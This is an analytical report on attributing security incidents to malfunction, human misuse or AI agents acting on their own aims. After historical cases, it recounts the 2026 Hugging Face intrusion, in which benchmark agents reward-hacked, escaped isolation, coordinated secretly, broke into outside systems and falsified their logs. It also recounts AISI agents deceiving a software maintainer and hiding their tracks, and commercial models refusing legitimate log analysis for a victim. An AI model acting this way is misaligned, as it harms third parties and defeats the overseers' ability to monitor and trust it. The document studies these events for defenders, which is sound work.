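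The login was real, but it was five months old. The district's contractor, Jim Mimlitz, had logged in that June while on a family holiday in Russia, to look at some data at the district's request. Associated Press (2011) reported that investigators had assumed somebody had stolen his password. Mimlitz said he could have cleared the matter up quickly if they had phoned him.

Everyone in the chain acted defensibly. The consultant noted an odd entry, the district passed it on in case it mattered, and the intelligence centre's job was to warn people. Nobody had learned anything new, but the claim became more definite each time somebody passed it on, until an unexplained login had become a hostile intrusion attributed to a named country and blamed for a damaged machine.

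ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial control systems, learned of the report on 16 November and sent people to the site to interview staff and collect records. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen credentials or malicious traffic from Russia. No customers were affected. ICS-CERT still did not know why the pump had failed, so, like the FAA, it ruled out an attack before it found the fault. In *Hack Against SCADA System*, Schneier quotes Wired's simpler explanation that pumps burn out. Before the correction, he had posted the story with a note that nobody knew whether the failure was deliberate, an accident or a fluke, which was a better first reading than the official one.

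According to ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress the false claim of a water pump hack. Even after the correction, the office defended its report as a success because it had generated interest, a standard that gives it no particular reason to check a story before sending it on.

### Solar Sunrise

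Baliga and colleagues cite the February 1998 intrusions into American military computers as a case of misidentification, but the case looks less clear-cut in the records from the time.

Officials had strong reasons to suspect Iraq. In an internal record, the FBI noted that the Defense Department was seriously concerned about the scale and timing of the intrusions, which continued while the United States prepared for major military operations. Officials told the press that month that at least 11 military systems were involved. The World Tribune's *U.S. defense sites invaded by young hackers, not Iraqis* (2000) later put the number at 200 or more and stated flatly that officials had mistakenly suspected Iraq.

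But officials soon had doubts. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that after about a week they were convinced it was "probably hackers", though an overseas element left them unsure. DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* records him saying this after the FBI had found the culprits, so hindsight may have affected his account. It has some support from before the news broke. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998), a bulletin of 26 February, reported officials as saying they had no evidence that the intruders were trying to disrupt deployments to the Gulf.

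Police work established who was responsible. A court authorised a wiretap on data traffic, and on 25 February, 24 days after the intrusions began, agents searched the homes of two Californian teenagers. They confessed and gave information about an Israeli. The National Security Archive describes the two as working under the direction of a teenage hacker in Israel.

The logs led only as far as a computer overseas, and however closely investigators studied them, they still needed a wiretap, authorized by a warrant, to see who was using it. The mistaken suspicion led to round-the-clock shifts, a crisis team and the mission to Abu Dhabi, but not to a strike on Iraq. If officials had been a little surer or in a little more of a hurry, the consequences could have been far worse.

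### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, processes prescriptions and payments for much of American medicine. On 21 February 2024 it told customers that it had a network interruption related to a cyber security issue. The next day, according to the Senate HELP Committee (2024), UnitedHealth told investors that a "suspected nation-state associated" attacker had got into its systems.

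Within days, a ransomware gang known as ALPHV or Blackcat claimed responsibility. House Oversight Democrats (2024) cite a CNBC report from the same month in which the company itself named the group. So the correction came within a week of the filing.

The evidence for this correction is weaker than in the other cases. Criminals sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out, and a state could use a gang's name as cover, so a gang's claim is not proof. The company's agreement makes the claim much stronger. The original statement is still hard to refute completely, because "associated" is vague and some criminal groups have connections in government.

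The wrong reading did no obvious harm by itself. UnitedHealth Group (2024) had isolated the affected systems as soon as it detected the intruder, which was the right response to either attacker. The isolation also stopped pharmacies across the country from processing prescriptions, and more than 100 of the company's applications were affected, as SecurityWeek's *State-Sponsored Group Blamed for Change Healthcare Breach* reports. Board Cybersecurity's *UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), from a tracker of cybersecurity incident filings, dates the break-in to 12 February and puts the total cost at $1 billion to $1.15 billion. Nearly all of this disruption and cost would have occurred whoever the company had blamed.

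The risk was that others might have acted on the statement. A government that took it at face value would have concluded that a foreign state was disabling medical care nationwide. The company itself could have had trouble with its insurers if its policy contained an exclusion like the one in Merck's, because they would have cited its own filing as evidence.

### Stuxnet

People made the reverse mistake with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, when they took an attack for ordinary breakdowns. The Oregon salmonella poisonings were also an attack first mistaken for an accident, and it again took about a year to find the correct cause.

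Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke, but in late 2009 or early 2010 the Natanz plant replaced about 1,000 of them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, considered this more than normal breakage would explain. Until then, the usual explanation for the centrifuges' poor performance had been mechanical and operational problems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed the failures in January 2010, but neither they nor, apparently, the technicians knew the cause, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, an extract from Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*.

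An attack is easy to hide in machines that often fail. If ten in a hundred normally break in some period, a rise to twelve will look like bad luck or a poor batch of parts. The attack showed in the figures only when far more centrifuges broke than usual. Even then, nobody could tell from the broken centrifuges why they had failed. Analysts elsewhere had to find the worm and work out what it was for.

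By December 2010 Albright and colleagues could say only that Stuxnet "could have" caused the losses, and they called their assessment preliminary. The correction therefore came most of a year after the inspectors noticed the losses, and at first it was only a well-supported guess.

Mistaking the attack for a malfunction let it continue. The operators replaced the broken centrifuges and restarted, and each new centrifuge was open to the same worm. It is unknown how many of the 1,000 machines a quicker diagnosis would have saved.

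### The six cases side by side

| Case | First reading | True cause | Time to correction | What corrected it | Cost of the error itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NotPetya (2017)** | Criminal ransomware | Destructive attack, which the US and UK attribute to the Russian military | Up to 48 hours for the purpose; 233 days for an official culprit | Analysis of the malware | Some pointless payments and delay in rebuilding; total unknown |
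| **Cloudflare (2025)** | DDoS attack | Faulty configuration file | About 2 hours at most | Engineers traced the file | Part of a longer outage; share unknown |
| **Illinois pump (2011)** | Russian intrusion | Probably ordinary wear | 13 days | Site visit, interviews, records | A public scare and a federal inquiry |
| **Solar Sunrise (1998)** | Possibly Iraq | Three teenagers | About a week to doubt it, 24 days to settle it | Wiretap, searches, confessions | Emergency shifts and a mission abroad |
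| **Change Healthcare (2024)** | State-linked attacker | Ransomware gang | Up to a week | The gang's claim, then the company | None identified |
| **Stuxnet (2009–10)** | Mechanical failure | Sabotage by malware | About a year | Outside analysts | More broken centrifuges; number unknown |

The times are only roughly comparable because they are measured from different events. Solar Sunrise is timed from the first intrusion, the pump from the first official report, and Stuxnet from the inspectors' visit.

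People generally took longer to recognize an attack they had mistaken for a breakdown than to correct a false alarm. This is probably because investigators look into a suspected attack and tend to discover if the suspicion is wrong, whereas a mechanic may replace a broken part without looking for the cause. However, the FBI wrongly suspected an attack on TWA Flight 800 for longer than people mistook the effects of Stuxnet for equipment failure.

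Recent events shaped several of the mistakes. Victims of NotPetya had just been through WannaCry, Cloudflare's staff had just fought off Aisuru, and the Pentagon was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. It is reasonable to consider such events, since attacks do come in runs, but responders tend to use the same event twice, first to suggest an explanation and then as evidence for it.

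Coincidence also contributed to these misreadings. Cloudflare's status page happened to fail that morning, and the contractor happened to have been in Russia. Responders to any large failure look at hundreds of details, so one or two will almost always look suspicious, however unlikely each seems on its own. It would help responders more to ask how many other details would have seemed just as suspicious. For the Illinois pump, any foreign login in the past half year would have seemed so.

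In most of the six cases, misreading the cause did much less damage than the incident. Isolating or rebuilding systems was the right response under several explanations, so a wrong guess made less difference than one might expect. But this depended on nobody taking drastic action. No government struck the party it suspected in any of these cases, and we cannot tell from them how close any government came to doing so.

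### What six remembered cases cannot show

These cases cannot show how often first readings are wrong, because they were chosen for having been misread. An operator that misread 20 of its 1,000 incidents could supply six such cases, and so could one that misread 500. Incidents that were diagnosed correctly at first, such as a server crash caused by the previous night's update, rarely get written up.

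Another gap works in the opposite direction, because a collection of misreadings can't include an attack that everybody took for a breakdown and nobody ever uncovered. Stuxnet is known because analysts happened to find the worm. So the sample exaggerates the share of errors that people eventually correct and probably understates misses compared with false alarms. The delay of a year is also misleading, because it comes only from cases where someone eventually found the cause.

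The entries in the "true cause" column are also less certain than they look. Governments have accused Russia of NotPetya without publishing much of their evidence, and ICS-CERT settled whether there had been an intrusion in Illinois while the pump was still being studied. Readers who already know how these cases ended will find the early clues more obvious than they were at the time.

The cases also cannot show how people will interpret incidents in which the AI system itself has an aim. In all of them, responders had to choose between a fault and a human attacker, or between one human attacker and another. A responder who studied them would learn to ask "is it us or them?", which leaves out the possibility that a program is pursuing its own aim without anyone having sent it.

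To calculate a usable error rate, operators would have to record what they think the cause is, and how sure they are, within the first hour of every incident. They would then compare these records with the final findings, including for the many incidents they read correctly. Cloudflare's post comes close, with its timeline and a screenshot of staff wondering about Aisuru, but it covers only a day when things went badly wrong.

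## How the cause of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was established

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, the attackers were AI agents acting without a human attacker, unlike in the six older cases. Hugging Face and OpenAI each published what they believed as they investigated, so readers can trace how the explanation changed. It took four days from Hugging Face's first account to establish whose agents were responsible. Five weeks after that, outside investigators published an account of what the agents had been trying to do.

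### What Hugging Face could see

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, three days after the company had locked the intruder out. Hugging Face had recognised that the intruder was using autonomous AI agents, but it did not know which model they ran on. It thought the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

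Both possibilities involve a person who picked a model and aimed it at Hugging Face, so the company first interpreted the incident as misuse. It was right that the agents worked autonomously, but wrong to assume that an attacker had deployed them. It noticed that their software seemed to derive from a security research tool, which in hindsight suggested a laboratory's test but at the time was equally consistent with a criminal using such a tool. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so Hugging Face had no obvious precedent to guide it.

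### Refusals by commercial models

Commercial models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 events because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody preparing one. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and says it did in hours what would usually take days.

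Nobody has said how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. The delay could have mattered, because Hugging Face's findings later helped to connect the intrusion to OpenAI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it is not clear that OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI would probably have noticed its agents misbehaving anyway, since its own alarm went off for a different reason, but it would have had less evidence to link their behavior to the intrusion.

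Filters also hindered outside investigators working at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, had this problem until OpenAI let them use its model GPT-5.6 Sol without filters. OpenAI gave Hugging Face similar access through a programme for trusted users, but only after the incident. Providers can't lift the filters for anyone who claims to be a victim, because attackers would make the same claim, but they could vet likely victims in advance. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

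### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can break into a program by exploiting a particular flaw. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from the internet and from one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. They used the store to send each other messages and to get out of the isolated environment.

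Staff saw signs of this several times.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **About 26 May** | During earlier work, an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| **27 June** | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
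| **4–5 July** | The store failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that an unauthorised user had administrator control | Took the store offline, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| **6–7 July** | No new signs reported | Started a rebuilt store, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and resumed the tests |

On 27 June, the responders saw that the agents were using the store to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. The company says that a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. The information had not reached them before the restart.

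OpenAI treated the July outage as a software security flaw. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests, much as an operator would after a malfunction. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, within a day of the restart, and later that day they set up a new message board by a different method.

OpenAI's responders knew from the first alert that the activity came from the company's own test, but they seem not to have settled its cause. The agents could have been blundering into systems while looking for packages, or they could have been working together to get round OpenAI's controls. Repairing the store and carrying on was dangerous only in the second case.

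This sequence depends on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues worked under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI had little reason to invent such embarrassing details, and it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But outsiders can't tell whether it omitted other embarrassing details.

### How the two investigations met

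On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in accounts connected with the package store. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active tests at 17:37. They still had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. The alert concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems, and most of that activity came after Hugging Face had locked them out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face to tell it what had happened.

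OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in somebody else's account on an outside service, and OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's realisation to this exchange.

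The matching credentials were not conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI says only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The address and the outside account were much harder to explain as coincidences. Hugging Face already had a clue pointing to OpenAI in its records, but nobody has said when its staff noticed it.

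It was still possible that an employee, or an intruder inside OpenAI, had told the agents to attack. Wijk and colleagues later examined the agents' instructions and found that the vast majority of the agents, and perhaps all, had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, which allowed them to use only the specified flaw in the target program. This is the best public evidence that there was no human attacker.

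OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July. The Record pointed out that the two companies' accounts did not fully match. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report describes these as parts of one operation, but on 21 July a reader could reasonably have wondered whether there had been two intrusions.

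OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack and had locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had overlooked this version on its own computers for six days, so a victim has little chance of accounting for every copy.

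### What the agents were after

Early explanations of the motive were vague or generous. The headline of a 22 July report, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), suggested rebellion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, a statement about the company rather than its agents.

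On 29 July Forlini suggested that the agents might not have regarded what they did as cheating. Part of her evidence came from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who had noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. That is good evidence that they were careful not to break things, but much weaker evidence about whether they thought they were allowed in. Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning.

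In its August report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to reward hacking, meaning that the agents looked for a way to score well without doing the task as intended. It said they were mainly trying to find the solutions online. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing the surrounding systems had become more common during the main model's training.

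In one training exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through a page that had no control for it. The agent changed the time by taking over the machine, and the training process rewarded it. Rewards of this kind could well have taught the model to break into systems when a task was impossible, though nobody intended that.

The report by Wijk and colleagues, published the same day, has a different emphasis. According to their shorter summary, the agents had found within four hours a way to work out the right answer to any task without solving it. But the agents had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each answer. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate.

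The agents broke into another company largely to get past a check they believed the scorer made. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

To measure the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

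| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

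The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate because the same file could serve both.

The two explanations therefore differ less than they seem to, because most of the agents were also looking for solutions and fooling a scorer is also reward hacking. The revision matters more for predicting where such agents would go next. Agents trying to understand a scorer might search any system they believed was connected to it, and some thought Hugging Face might host part of the test.

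Reward hacking also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the outcome would help the others. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed much of the work. Stopping a single agent would not have ended the project.

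### How outsiders checked the explanation

Wijk and colleagues made three two-day working visits to OpenAI. On the first, at the end of July, they had about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit. It had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how typical they were.

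On the second visit, in early August, they tested this by picking random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that roughly 30% of the activity was covered.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. On the third visit, in mid-August, the investigators drew 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. This test is valuable because it does not depend on trusting OpenAI's choice of transcripts, although OpenAI also supplied the message board data. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

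The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the larger collection, that agents had succeeded in falsifying records of their own actions. If they had published after the first visit, their account would have been too favourable to the agents.

The inquiry was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions but admit that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. Their scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour, so OpenAI is the only source on that.

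### Falsified records and an unreliable analyst

Wijk and colleagues reported small falsifications in at least 96 transcripts. The agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while the machine ran another. Every case the investigators found was an obvious test, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". They could not rule out subtler falsifications.

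OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, Wijk and colleagues found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report addresses the discrepancy.

The agents showed little interest in falsifying their chain of thought, even though a scorer that could read it would have caught them. They seem to have assumed that nobody would score it. The evidence about their motive therefore comes from the part of the record they had least reason to fake. Investigators may not have this advantage again, because an agent that expects people to read its reasoning has a reason to disguise it.

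Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen access to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

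Wijk and colleagues caught no outright lies, but they were not confident they would have noticed one. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage the model to do the same. Having another developer's model analyse a sample would have been a useful check, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor or running an open-weight model on site.

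### Which of the three causes it was

The incident could reasonably be called a malfunction. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks by mistake, let them share a system they could use to communicate, and trained the main model in ways that rewarded similar behaviour. Its staff then let a suspicious test continue. Without those errors, the attack would probably not have happened.

But a malfunctioning system does not knowingly pursue the harm, and these agents apparently did. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, so the agents could reach that conclusion. When one asked the others whether it should e-mail a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found three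 to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

By the definitions used here, the intrusion was adversarial action by an AI system, and the developer's errors made it possible. The definition does not require malice towards Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they knowingly acted against the wishes of the people running it and of the company they broke into.

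Two things weaken this conclusion. Wijk and colleagues looked for awareness of wrongdoing in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say exactly how many agents had it. Some agents may also have thought the requests on the message board were legitimate instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. That might excuse an agent that joined late and followed another agent's instructions, but it is a poor excuse for the agents that planned the attack.

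OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which could mean either an honest mistake or deliberate rule-breaking. OpenAI's technical report also calls the incident an outlier, and says that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers use. That is relevant to how often customers might see such behaviour, but it is less reassuring about research systems, where another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions within a month of the report.

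### If each party had known on the first day

Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. These steps made sense whoever was responsible, so it would have contained the intrusion in much the same way if it had identified the cause correctly at first. It had also named no suspect, so its mistaken first judgment about the cause did little harm.

If Hugging Face had phoned OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests six days before its own alarm went off. That would have prevented the worst of the attack on OpenAI's systems, which came on 19 July. Police would also have known they were not looking for a criminal gang. After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

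OpenAI had the most to gain from an earlier diagnosis. If its staff had recognised on 27 June that the agents were deliberately getting round controls, they could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But stopping one test might only have postponed the problem, since agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it. To prevent the problem, OpenAI would probably have had to withdraw the model, as it did four weeks later.

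OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff did receive alerts in June and July, so another alert might not have been enough. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts looks more useful. It expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This amounts to a presumption of hostile action inside the company's own systems. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they should have stopped the test.

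Even fully knowing the cause of the intrusion would not have explained why a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They included all the agents that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so its defenders faced the full group for less time than they might have.

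## What evidence can tell the three causes apart

Investigators could answer most questions about the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had both the agents' instructions and their written reasoning. Responders to another incident may have only one of these, or neither. How much they can conclude depends on whether their evidence is about what a person intended or what the AI system knew.

Account records, payments and instructions are mostly evidence about the people involved, while the chain of thought, logs of the model's actions and replays are mostly evidence about the system. Network traces usually arrive first but are weak evidence about either. The times below are rough estimates.

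| Evidence | What it separates best | Who usually holds it | How soon it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network traces** | An AI agent from a person typing | The victim and its internet providers | Minutes to hours | Attackers send traffic through other people's machines |
| **Account and payment records** | Misuse from the other two causes | The company that provides the model | Days, or longer if police need a court order | Somebody may have stolen the account |
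| **Prompts, the instructions a model receives** | Misuse from the other two causes | The agent's operator and the model's provider | Minutes for one's own agent, days or more for a stranger's | Each instruction may look harmless by itself |
| **Chain of thought** | Malfunction from adversarial action | The provider, sometimes the operator | Hours for one agent, weeks for thousands | The model may leave out or disguise its reasons |
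| **Tool logs, the record of commands a model ran** | Malfunction from adversarial action | The operator | Hours | A capable agent may alter them |
| **Replays of the model** | Malfunction from adversarial action | Anyone who can run the same model, usually the developer | Days to weeks | The model may behave differently the second time |

### Why speed does not reveal whose aim an AI served

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese-linked group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude against about 30 organisations. The report treats the pace of the operation as proof that a model was working autonomously and not just advising a person. At the operation's peak, the group's accounts sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests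 that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

That reasoning is sound, since no person can type that fast. But people chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

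A clue helps separate two causes only if it is more likely under one than the other. Activity at machine speed is equally likely whether a criminal is using an agent or an agent is pursuing its own aim. It is also likely in a malfunction, for example when a maintenance agent misreads a request and applies the wrong setting to 1,000 servers. Speed therefore rules out only a person working by hand.

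Even that is less informative than it used to be. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says defenders can now assume that all attackers use AI in some way. He mentions criminals who carried out a mass campaign in six hours.

The daily and weekly timing of the same traffic is also useful evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that GTG-1002 mostly operated from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. It probably kept these hours because people had to approve each stage. A daily rhythm in very fast traffic is therefore reasonable evidence of a human supervisor. The absence of a rhythm is only weak evidence that nobody was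 supervising, because a person can start an agent and leave it running overnight.

### Accounts, payments and prompts

Anthropic could see the prompts GTG-1002 had typed. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Someone who saw only a few of the prompts could mistake the attack for routine security work, but the full set would make it clear that people had directed it.

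The prompts also help show whether Claude was deceived. If it accepted the story about defensive testing, the case is misuse alone rather than a mixture of misuse and adversarial action. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Outside experts had doubts about the report. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical details that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has accessed their systems. Klein said that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, said nobody outside Anthropic knew how often people had needed to intervene. Klein said the hardest part was the software that directed Claude, which people had built.

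These doubts mostly concern how much of the work Claude did. They don't weaken the classification as misuse, and the case for it is stronger if people did more of the work than Anthropic suggested. The attribution to China is more open to question. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein cited similarities to the behaviour and infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, and a list of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, but said he could not disclose everything. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, reports only a "likely China nexus".

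In November 2026, Google analysts found a different kind of evidence on an attacker's exposed server, which held victims' data and a system called exploit_agent. The system connected several AI models, used newly published software fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, and attacked websites without a person approving any step. The victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education sites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

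The intrusions described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) were misuse, even though no human took part in them, because somebody had built the system to attack. The article quotes a label in a configuration file, "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". A French publisher with only its own logs could not have seen that label, so it could not have told exploit_agent from an agent acting on its own. Google could tell the difference because the attacker had left a server open, which responders can't count on.

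The evidence about who built the system is thin. Comments in the code were in Russian, and Google did not name a group or state. Somebody who wanted to implicate Russians could have written the comments or copied them from somebody else's code. One comment was an instruction to enter access keys in the file rather than in a chat, which sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant. If a model wrote it, the person it was helping probably used Russian, though anyone can ask a model to write in Russian.

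Account and payment records are more useful than code comments if the account belongs to the person using it. In 2026 Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, dealt with several attackers who had broken into companies' cloud accounts to use the AI services on them. Some victims incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and criminals resell such access in underground shops. In these cases, tracing the account or its payments leads an investigator to a victim.

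The attacker may not need an account. Symantec researchers set up a decoy AI service to study attacks, and captured the instructions of an agent that looked for unprotected AI services and ran on them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that this hides the attackers' identity and prevents the model's provider from banning them. In such a case, accurate provider records may still point to the wrong person.

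### Chain of thought and tool logs in the AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had almost every kind of evidence when its own agents misbehaved. On 28 July 2026, its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all related tests within an hour.

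AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

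That maintainer saw what appeared to be several people pushing a suspicious change, which looks like the work of a criminal group or a state. Nothing the maintainer could see would have distinguished misuse from adversarial action by an AI. AISI could tell the two apart because it had written the agents' instructions, and it says it never told the agents to deceive anyone. The first alert also came late, since the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

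It was harder to tell whether the agent had made a mistake. The best evidence is that when somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Concealment is usually better evidence than damage that an agent knew what it was doing, because a confused agent has no particular reason to hide its actions.

AISI calls its evidence mixed on whether the agent understood that the people were real. An agent that believed it was in a fictional exercise might deceive the characters and hide its tracks as part of the game, without expecting to hurt anybody. AISI also says that faulty instructions led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the exercise within its rules, but agents in other runs had everything they needed and still broke the rules. On balance, the agent's behavior looks more like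 adversarial action than malfunction, partly because an agent that researches real maintainers has some reason to know that they exist.

Counting accounts could also have misled AISI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Several actors can therefore use one identity, just as one agent used several identities in the campaign against the maintainer.

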